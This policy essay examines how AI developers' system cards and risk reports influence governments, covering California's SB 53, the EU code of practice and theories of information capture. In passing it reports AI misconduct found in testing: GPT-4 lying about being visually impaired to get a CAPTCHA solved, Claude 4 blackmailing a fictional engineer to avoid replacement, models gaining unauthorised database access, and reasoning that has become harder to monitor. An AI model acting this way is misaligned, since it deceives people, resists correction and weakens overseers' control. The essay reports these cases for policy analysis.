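# How AI developers' own safety documents shape what governments fear and what they act on

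## What these documents are and how they reach governments

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document, commonly called a system card, that describes what the model can do, how the company tested it, what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. Some developers also write risk reports, in which they assess how much danger remains from their models and argue that it is acceptable. Both are self-reported safety documents, since the developer writes them. Officials often read them before anyone outside the company has tested the model.

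Such a document might influence a government in two ways. It might change officials' threat perception, meaning what they believe could go wrong, how likely they think it is and how urgent. Or it might change the agenda, the short list of problems they are currently working on. An official can believe for years that AI-assisted hacking is a serious danger without anyone in the ministry being assigned to it. Whether a document has this kind of influence, whether it is accurate and whether anyone checks it are separate questions. For example, an alarming system card could influence a government and be accurate without anyone outside the developer ever testing its claims.

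### From model card to risk report

The system card grew out of the "model card", a short document that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed in 2019 should come with every machine-learning model. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists the usual contents: intended uses, foreseeable unintended uses, performance across different groups of people, a description of the data, and ethical caveats. Mitchell and her colleagues intended the card for people deciding whether and how to use the model.

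Meta introduced system cards in 2022 because it reasoned that products often combine several models, so a card for one model reveals little about the whole product. The same image classifier can help one product filter out harmful posts and another recommend posts. Meta's cards explained products to ordinary users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, instead described the dangers the company had looked for in a new model and what it had found, and this meaning of the term lasted. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 OpenAI's cards included outside evaluations and Anthropic's followed the tests in its own safety framework, the policy in which a developer states which abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Google kept the name "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes".

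These documents have no common format, and their contents vary widely. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, including the 4.5% that came from Wikipedia. For LLaMA 2, the company disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA complained that readers cannot easily tell whether a developer is hiding information or does not have it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. They found a card for 498 of them but safety-specific fields for only 376. The identity of a model's developer predicted how thorough its card was, but the model's popularity did not. The study covered models that anyone can download, not the restricted ones that worry governments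 most, and counting safety keywords is a crude measure of quality. Still, the existence of a card is weak evidence that it contains much.

Risk reports are the newest of these documents. A system card mostly records tests of a particular model at release, whereas a risk report presents an argument that the company can revise between releases. The two kinds of document now depend on each other. In its card of September 2026, Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the reasoning behind one of its main judgements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card that followed in November, lists a section called "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning an account of what has changed. An official who reads only the latest card may therefore see the changes without the original argument.

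### One card, part by part

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of a developer's safety document. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards.

These documents draw on tests of what a model can do. In cybersecurity, Anthropic ran the model on several sets of tasks, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and reports that it matched or beat the earlier Mythos 5 across the company's internal suite. Anthropic concludes that the model is the strongest it has released for cyber work.

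Next, Anthropic compares the model with danger thresholds from its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It rates the risk from automated AI research as low. For misalignment, where the model itself pursues harmful ends, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic both set the thresholds and judged the model against them, though the raised misalignment estimate shows that its judgements can become less flattering to the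 company.

The part on safeguards describes the measures meant to stop users from misusing the model. Fable 5.1 has classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block the risky ones. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and acknowledges that they will block some harmless requests. It also allows every user one clearly dual-use activity, searching source code for vulnerabilities. It reports no evidence of a jailbreak (a trick for getting around the safeguards) of critical severity.

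The summary includes little about outside testers. Anthropic writes that the findings of METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, were consistent with the company's view of automated research. METR's report has its own section in the November card.

The last step is the release decision. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, and it kept this arrangement for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This makes the card harder to check, because Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Mythos and a researcher with an ordinary account can only get Fable.

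The developer's staff write the card, including its summaries of what outside testers found, while the testers write their own underlying reports. Approval is also internal, and neither Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework required an outsider to sign off. Anthropic's policy gave the release decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's framework gave it to the company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group.

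OpenAI's cards have the same basic parts under other names. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the thresholds are "High" and "Critical", and the tracked dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that evaluations by Apollo Research, a private safety group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute fill about three of the first 70 pages. The section on OpenAI's internal use of the model starts and ends on the same page.

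### Three routes to officials

The simplest route is publication. Officials can download a system card, and so can the journalists, advisers and lobbyists who talk to them.

Private briefings are the second route, and the one outsiders know least about. NTIA notes that some disclosures, such as information about very large training runs, might go to government confidentially. It also cites leading developers' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which included working toward sharing information with governments about dangerous or emerging capabilities. A company can reveal things in a briefing that would be reckless to publish, such as how a particular attack works. Neither side has to release a record, so nobody else can compare what officials heard with what the public card contains.

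The third route is a filing required by law or by a code that implements one. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model assists with weapons or evades control. The law sets separate duties for released models and for models used internally, according to its entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

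The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The relevant part, found in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. Those that sign must prepare a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models.

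| | SB 53 transparency report | SB 53 internal-use summary | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents for large developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Detailed case that the risks are acceptable, with test results, safeguards and any available reports by outside evaluators |
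| Who receives it | The public | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU AI Office |
| When | At or before release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | By market release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts the company's good faith and has an interim report |
| What stays confidential | Passages the developer redacts to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with law | The whole filing, which is exempt from the state's public-records law | The full report; the public version is a summary, due only where needed to assess or reduce risk |

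AGORA's text is explicit that a system card can satisfy the first of these duties. So for a company that already published good cards, SB 53 mostly made an existing practice mandatory, an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers must explain the nature of any redaction, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. But they only have to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and a company could comply by reporting that none were.

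The EU report is considerably more detailed. Under the terms in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a company must state the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold and describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may be the most useful part, since an official who reads them can disagree with the company's scoring, although the company still designs and chooses most of the tests. The AI Office receives everything unredacted unless national security law forbids it. The code also sets out a more structured process for internal approval. In its suggested arrangement, a board committee or similar body oversees the risk, and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it.

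### Degrees of independence

An independent assessment is a judgement of a model's risks by a body that the developer does not control. Control is a matter of degree, and depends on who chooses the testers, who pays them, who grants access and who decides what to publish. Testing arrangements fall roughly into four steps:

1. The company tests its own model. It controls the whole process, and most of the results in a typical system card come from here.
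2. The company hires or invites outside testers, as with METR and Apollo Research. They reach their own findings, but the company picks them, sets the terms of access and need not ask them back.
3. A government body tests by agreement, as the UK's AI Security Institute did for GPT-6 Astra. The public pays, so the testers do not depend on the developer for income. They do depend on it for access.
4. A public authority tests under legal power, and the developer cannot lawfully refuse. In the EU, the Commission's powers to demand access to models took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

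One document can draw on several of these, and the GPT-6 Astra card uses the first three. The order also doesn't reflect skill. A company's own team has the most time with the model and knows best how to get the most out of it, so a government inspector with full legal powers but only a week to work could easily miss what that team found.

The boundaries are blurry in places, particularly around hired testers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code's requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models in addition to the company's own staff. The code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But the developer still selects them, and in some circumstances may go without them if it justifies doing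 so. An audit differs in that it checks whether a company's practices and statements match its commitments or the law, and the auditor may never test the model.

### Why regulators know less

Developers nearly always know more about their models than regulators do, because they hold the training data, the unpublished test results and the versions without safeguards. They lose some of that advantage once a model is on sale, because users report problems and researchers, journalists and competitors examine the model, whether or not the developer cooperates.

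None of this happens with a model that only the company's employees use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that the regulatory gap is widest for these models, and that the stakes can be higher too. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them read proprietary code, change experimental software or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do. The paper contrasts internal AI use with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

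They also identify a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law and then demands information from it. With an internal model, the regulator needs facts such as the model's computing power and uses to establish jurisdiction, but cannot demand them until jurisdiction is clear. They examine a federal bill that would let the US government request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know whom to ask.

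California's internal-use filings help only partly with this. They contain summaries, not the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for verifying them. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose it assesses a system in January, then retrains it slightly and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be able to do far more, even if no single change seemed large enough to disclose. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the state learns little from these reports about the ordinary use that preceded the incidents.

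In Europe, the detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework. The Model Report may also be due for some internal models, because on one reading of the AI Act, a company that builds a model into a working internal system has already placed it on the market. Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

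Legal access alone would not close the gap, because governments also need staff to use it. When the EU code came out in 2025, the chairs who drafted its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they wrote that the existing staff were exceptional, but so few and so pressed by deadlines that nobody had the job of following frontier AI developments.

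## The view that developers' documents set the terms of debate

An office as short-staffed as the EU's AI Office has to rely on others' existing work, and for a new AI model that usually means the developer's. On one view, this lets developers decide much of what governments discuss about AI risk, even if every number they publish is correct. Whoever first describes a danger in detail chooses what to call it, how to measure it and how much of it is acceptable. Later writers, including critics, have that account to respond to and little time to start from scratch.

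Political scientists and lawyers have studied this kind of influence in other industries for decades. They describe at least three ways information can give a company power over officials without bribes or threats, and a system card would have a different effect under each.

### Free research for busy officials

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, popularised the term "information subsidy" in a 1982 book. An organisation provides one when it seeks influence by making selected information easy to obtain, so that people who are short of time use more of it than they otherwise would. A press release does this for a reporter on a deadline. Gandy later observed in *Toward a Political Economy of Framing* that scholars had accepted the idea as a way to assess power in policymaking but had mostly applied it to the media.

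Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, built a similar idea into a model of lawmakers. They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if lobbying is meant to persuade legislators or buy their votes. One study of farm groups implied that a vote on the 1985 farm bill cost them only about $180 in extra donations. Hall and Deardorff explain the pattern by arguing that legislators mainly lack time and staff.

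In the model, a legislator divides limited effort between one issue, A, and everything else. Persuasion would change how much the legislator cares about A, whereas a subsidy lets the same office achieve more without changing those preferences. If a lobbyist hands over a finished speech, the legislator may spend most of the time saved on other things. But usually the help works like a matching grant, because an aide has to drop other work to use it. Progress on A then takes less effort relative to progress on everything else, so the office does more on A and may do less on other issues.

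A system card fits this theory quite well. A state senator who already worries about AI and biological weapons might have only one aide for technology. The aide could never test the latest model, but could find results and quotable sentences in its card in an afternoon. If the aide then drafts a bill on biological risk, and a bill on automated hiring waits until next year, the card has changed the senator's agenda without changing anyone's perception of the threat. The theory therefore supports a limited version of the view that developers steer officials. By this route, a company can direct the efforts of officials who share its concerns, but it can't create those concerns.

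The comparison with lobbying is imperfect, because lobbyists choose whom to help and tailor the material, whereas Anthropic's opponents can quote its system cards as easily as its allies can. Governments can also ask for the subsidy. In *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, a 2019 model of informational lobbying, policymakers sometimes induce lobbies to provide such help. Laws like California's SB 53, which orders developers to write risk assessments, fit that description reasonably well. Hall and Miler (2008) extend the argument to oversight, where lobbyists subsidise individual legislators who contest an agency's decisions, so the help need not go straight to the regulator.

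### Too much to sift

A company can also gain power from information that is expensive for others to use. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency makes rules on pollution and toxic chemicals. The law requires the agency to consider all the input it receives, no matter how much there is or how technical it is, so well-funded parties keep sending comments, memoranda and petitions. Poorer groups can't afford to read it all and drop out, so the agency loses people who might have pointed out which parts were irrelevant or wrong.

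Wagner calls the lack of incentive to sift information "filter failure", and the resulting control over outcomes "information capture". A party can win this way by wearing its opponents down, without convincing anyone. Capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the company doesn't intend to manipulate them. Frontier AI developers have everything Wagner says serious players need: convenient access to the relevant information, plenty of technical and legal resources, and a lot at stake.

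Still, Wagner's account depends largely on a legal duty to consider what is submitted, and nobody has that duty with a system card. A closer parallel is a mandatory filing such as the EU's Model Report, which a small office receives in full. The length of a published card probably matters in a different way, because a reader without time for the whole document reads the summary, which the developer also wrote.

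The term "information capture" is also used more loosely, for any influence a company gains over a regulator by controlling the information the regulator works from. The company does not have to overwhelm the regulator with documents. A developer that alone can test a model without its safeguards would have this influence even if its card were two pages long. Engstrom (2013) describes a related theory of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry brings regulators to think as it does. These broader ideas fit AI better than Wagner's, but they are much harder to test. An outside observer cannot tell whether a regulator accepted a company's view because the evidence was good or absorbed it through dependence on the company.

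### A ready-made problem

The third theory concerns which problems governments take up. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon distinguished conditions from problems. People put up with a bad condition for years, and it becomes a problem once they believe the government should do something about it. Even then, action needs a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same moment, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people who already have a definition of the problem and a proposal have a large advantage over those who start writing when the window opens.

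*Agenda Setting and the Politics of Information* (2016) describes the work of Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones as having shaped research on agenda setting. They stressed that governments can attend to only a few issues at once. Most policies therefore hardly change for long periods, then change fast when a new understanding of the issue takes hold.

Developers' safety frameworks offer governments many problems that are already defined. When a developer announces that its model has crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, the possibility that AI might someday help hackers changes from a condition into a problem with a date and a measurement, and the framework supplies a remedy in the form of stricter safeguards. A window for this kind of material opened in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious AI safety bill, and asked for a solution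 based more firmly on evidence.

### The California report before and after

Newsom commissioned a working group led by three senior academics. It published a draft on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 submissions in response. The final version, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, followed on June 17. Their list of changes includes "multiple paragraphs" on new empirical evidence of risk. In the final text they write that evidence on two dangers had grown even since March: AI helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and humans losing control of AI. They then turn to what companies had reported about themselves:

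- OpenAI, in late February, rated risk as "Medium" for those weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy.
- Anthropic, in its late-February card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards.
- Google, in its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.
- OpenAI, in its April card for o3 and o4-mini, judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.
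- Anthropic, in its May card for Claude Opus 4, explained that it had added the stricter safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

The two February items predate the draft, so only the other three were new. Bommasani and colleagues also drew on outside work, including a test on which o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, and research on models that scheme or exploit loopholes in their goals. But most of the update on weapons and hacking came from the three companies' cards.

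It is less clear that the cards changed any conclusions. When the draft came out in March, CalMatters, a California news outlet, reported that the group was already pushing lawmakers to require more transparency about how companies make and operate AI models. That remained the main recommendation in June, though the new evidence made the case for acting sound more urgent.

The system cards may have had more effect on which risks the June update covered. The working group took its general picture of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report classed three kinds of risk as having growing but unclear evidence: large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. The June update has new evidence on the last two but none on job effects, which developers seldom measure in their system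 cards. The theory of information subsidies would predict this pattern. The group's scope could also explain it, since the group had left out the future of work because of how it understood Newsom's request.

Bommasani and colleagues rely on company evidence but are wary of it. They discuss how tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew, though they doubt that AI companies share the same motives. They conclude that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their technology and that assessment by outsiders is essential.

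### From company cards to SB 53

The best evidence linking system cards to a legal text is *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on July 16. To show that loss of control is a real concern, the committee recounts two examples from system cards. In OpenAI's, GPT-4 told a human worker that it was visually impaired so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to block bots. In Anthropic's, Claude 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The committee also cites two experiments from other sources.

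Further on, the committee repeats the Google and OpenAI passages that Bommasani and colleagues had quoted, and observes that both developers framed the danger in terms of thresholds, while the bill covered only testing procedures and safeguards. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to an amendment requiring developers to publish their thresholds and report when a model crosses them. OpenAI's sentence, written in April, had reached the governor's advisers by June and helped to justify the amendment in July.

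The committee proposed other changes at the same time. One limited the law to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure the committee notes Anthropic had "recently referenced", in a post published nine days earlier. Another would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. By the time the bill became law, the revenue figure for the heaviest duties had risen to $500 million. Legislators had kept the duty to define thresholds, which was the requirement closest to what companies already did, and dropped the audits that would have checked compliance with it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September version as a "very light-touch" bill.

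A comparison of particular terms gives a mixed picture:

| Feature | Earlier version | Version in SB 53 or the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of danger | OpenAI's 2023 framework: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy | EU code: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control. July draft of SB 53: such weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human involvement, evading control |
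| Capability thresholds | Developers' frameworks from 2023 onward | SB 53: developers must define and publish their own. EU code: developers define risk tiers and justify them |
| Size of company | Anthropic's July 2025 proposal: $100 million in revenue | SB 53: $100 million in the July amendments, $500 million in the final law |
| Size of catastrophe | OpenAI's 2025 framework: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | SB 53: more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in July, more than 50 in the final law, or over $1 billion in damage |
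| Computing power used in training | President Biden's 2023 executive order: 10^26 operations | SB 53: the same |

The lists of dangers are very similar, but most of the numbers differ. California's definition of catastrophe covers far smaller events than OpenAI's, and the state took its computing threshold from the federal government.

Legislators also have their own reasons to borrow from developers' documents. Defending SB 1047 in 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the bill was not onerous, partly because its risk assessments matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". A company can hardly call its own published policy unworkable. Advocacy organisations sponsored SB 53, and two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, which suggests that the bill was not a case of industry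 capture.

### Rules that companies fill in

The wording that laws borrow from developers' documents may matter less than the decisions that laws leave to developers. SB 53 requires developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't specify how high those thresholds should be. A developer could set a high threshold, stay below it and still comply with the law.

The EU AI Office can now demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the code of practice leaves developers to decide what information is relevant, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when they have tested enough. These decisions are partly value judgements that look technical, so officials may not realise there is anything to dispute.

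Two of the examples come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it declines a task in a test, evaluators can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overstating the model's abilities to missing one. The card also reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its alignment (its disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard. It stated that it would not accept any further loss in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

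Martino Lena's last example is about access. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Martino Lena allows that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but says the public was relying on a company's discretion each time.

The monitoring example is the most troubling of these because OpenAI set the limit on acceptable loss at the point its model had already reached. The refusal example is weaker evidence of self-serving definitions, since OpenAI's choice made its model look more dangerous and OpenAI disclosed that choice in the card. A regulator who disliked it could ask for the scores to be recalculated.

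Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life cycle where such judgements arise. Developers would have to place their decisions, and the principles behind them, within it. The Office would not dictate the answers, but it could compare companies and question the outliers. This seems useful and fairly cheap, though developers would still write most of the entries. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, goes further and calls for an AI Office that can evaluate offensive cyber abilities itself instead of depending on developers' word. It notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to petition Anthropic for weeks to get access to Claude Mythos.

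### Risks that the cards leave out

If developers' documents set the terms of debate, we would expect officials who read them to pay less attention to risks the documents don't measure. Model cards for frontier models concentrate on weapons, hacking, autonomy and misalignment. They seldom estimate job losses, market concentration or how many people a model's users defraud, though most of these would be hard to measure before release anyway.

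SB 53 has much the same focus. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents, so a harm that builds up slowly across millions of users doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues, following the International AI Safety Report, list scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliability and privacy violations as harms with clear and established evidence. Most of the risks in SB 53 are from the group where the evidence is growing but disputed. The strength of the evidence therefore can't explain the law's focus, though a legislator could reasonably put these risks first because they might kill many people.

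In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace describe a consequential omission from a model card. In 2023 a researcher found child sexual abuse material in a public collection of 400 million captioned images. A model trained on data from the organisation behind that collection had over a million downloads in September 2024, but its card warned only of "disturbing content". The card mentioned neither the finding nor that the organisation's new filter had correctly tagged just 4 of 12 harmful items in a check of 3,000 image-text pairs. An official who relied on the card would have had no reason to ask about either.

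Brooks and her co-authors want plain-language cards for policymakers, with a section on effects on society, including work and schools. A federal standards agency would design the template. Companies would lose some control over the headings, but they would join voluntarily and still supply most of the content.

States have still acted on risks that developers' documents leave out. By mid-2025, Utah required some chatbots to identify themselves as artificial, Colorado had put a duty of care on developers and users of automated decision systems, and California had passed a law on watermarking AI-generated content. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. These risks are neglected mostly in debates about frontier models, where officials depend most on developers for information.

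### Resemblance without influence

Defenders of the companies can fairly reply to much of this that two documents may resemble each other because both borrowed from a third, and AI safety has many such possible sources. Researchers worried about engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and uncontrollable AI well before any company published a safety framework. METR, which now tests models for several developers, helped develop the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. A legislator who adopts capability thresholds might therefore be following either Anthropic or the people who influenced it.

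The same people are also involved in several of these efforts. The reviewers of California's draft included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI; Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist sceptical of many claims about catastrophic AI. Because the community is so small, shared vocabulary is weak evidence about who influenced whom.

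Citations are only slightly better evidence. Nobody appears to have published a count of how many sources in the International AI Safety Report came from AI companies. A high share would be hard to interpret, because companies employ many of the leading researchers and some experiments require access to an unreleased model. A writer can also cite the only available measurement without accepting the company's interpretation of it.

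The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the view. Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits. It came before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had published any of the cards that California's advisers quoted in 2025, so those cards cannot explain why Wiener wanted a law. Even the amendment on thresholds may be something the committee already wanted before it found the quotations. That would fit Hall and Deardorff's theory that officials use free research to pursue aims they already have.

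*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills, the EU AI Act and voluntary company frameworks up to June 2026. It finds an emerging consensus on broad outlines but continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope. If developers controlled the definitions, one might also expect governments to converge on them.

A sharper test is whether governments follow when a company changes its mind. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. Three months later, the final EU code kept harmful manipulation on its list, so every company that signs must assess a risk that OpenAI had dropped.

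## The view that developers' documents are the right place to start

People who defend self-reporting can accept most of the evidence that developers' documents influence governments. They argue that someone has to write the first account of a new model's dangers, and that the developer is best placed to do it. Few of them think governments should rely on that account alone.

### What only developers know

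Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that policymakers can't choose sensible goals for regulation without knowing what the models can do, and that developers hold much of this information. They say regulators were caught off guard with the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Three of the ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so they weren't disinterested, though the paper also calls for reporting that helps outsiders verify developers' claims.

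Outsiders can gather some evidence, but mostly after something has gone wrong. The public AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports of harm when Kolt and colleagues wrote their paper. It covers only tangible harms from systems already in use, so it leaves out near misses and dangers that developers anticipate. This gap is serious for catastrophic risks, because officials want to act before the first case. A developer that sees a near miss during testing could report it the same day.

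Independent tests usually need the developer's cooperation too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses placing outside assessors inside a company, as METR has done in pilots, and describes a trade-off. A developer may be more willing to host assessors if the public never learns that they came, but then nobody outside can judge the quality of the assessment, and the company faces no public pressure to fix what the assessors found. One compromise gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the assessors keep control of the report. Under any of these arrangements, officials need some idea of where to send assessors, and the company's own account is the obvious source.

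The argument about timing comes from *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how California should implement SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. They disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues first set out this approach in their report for Governor Newsom.

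Singer and colleagues add that in the year after SB 53 passed, several hypothetical risks became real. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. A state that had waited for independent proof of such abilities would have had no reporting system when models developed them.

The Carnegie report discloses that several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' filings under SB 53. According to the disclosures, all three finished their work on the report before they moved. The report also calls for stronger outside evaluation, which a company's advocate would have little reason to request. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI are still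 relevant to judging the report's advice on how to oversee developers.

The weak point of this approach is verification. California has so far done more to set up a system that trusts developers than to check whether they comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. Singer and colleagues partly concede this, writing that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

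### Why companies might reveal everything

Two 1981 economics papers give a reason to expect candour even when no law requires it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of 0 to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many apples a box holds. The seller can reveal as much or as little as it likes but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

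If the label on a box promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the exact number.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI developers. Suppose five companies have each tested whether their model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the true danger runs from 1 for the safest model to 5 for the worst:

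1. If all five stay silent, a regulator assumes the average, 3, for each of them. The companies at 1 and 2 are safer than that, so they publish.
2. The average among the silent companies is now 4, so the company at 3 publishes.
3. Only the companies at 4 and 5 remain, with an average of 4.5, so the company at 4 publishes.
4. The last company can stay silent, but the regulator now knows that its model is a 5.

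Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* with what he called a persuasion game. In one of his examples, a regulated firm chooses which data to show its regulator. It can withhold data but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator assumes that any missing data are very unfavourable, so the firm does best by disclosing everything.

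On this theory, officials could get companies to tell the truth mostly by being suspicious of them. Grossman concluded that the government has no reason to require disclosure if it is costless, but he urged "extreme caution" about that conclusion because real disclosure often has costs.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Unravelling happens only if outsiders can check a company's claims and disclosure costs the company little. Readers must also know what information the company has, notice when some is missing and assume the worst about it. AI developers' documents only partly meet these conditions.

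Anyone with access to a model can check a company's reported score on a public benchmark by rerunning the test. A claim that the remaining risk is low is closer to one of Grossman's other examples, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world, which is too vague to verify. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about how companies develop AI makes it difficult or impossible for outsiders to assess self-reported safety claims.

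*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure can survive even when publishing hurts a company, as long as it never leaves the company worse off than if everyone believed the worst about it. Most test results probably meet this condition, but the details of a working cyberattack don't, because publishing them would help attackers. Companies therefore have a good reason to withhold some facts, and a company can also give that reason to hide a bad one.

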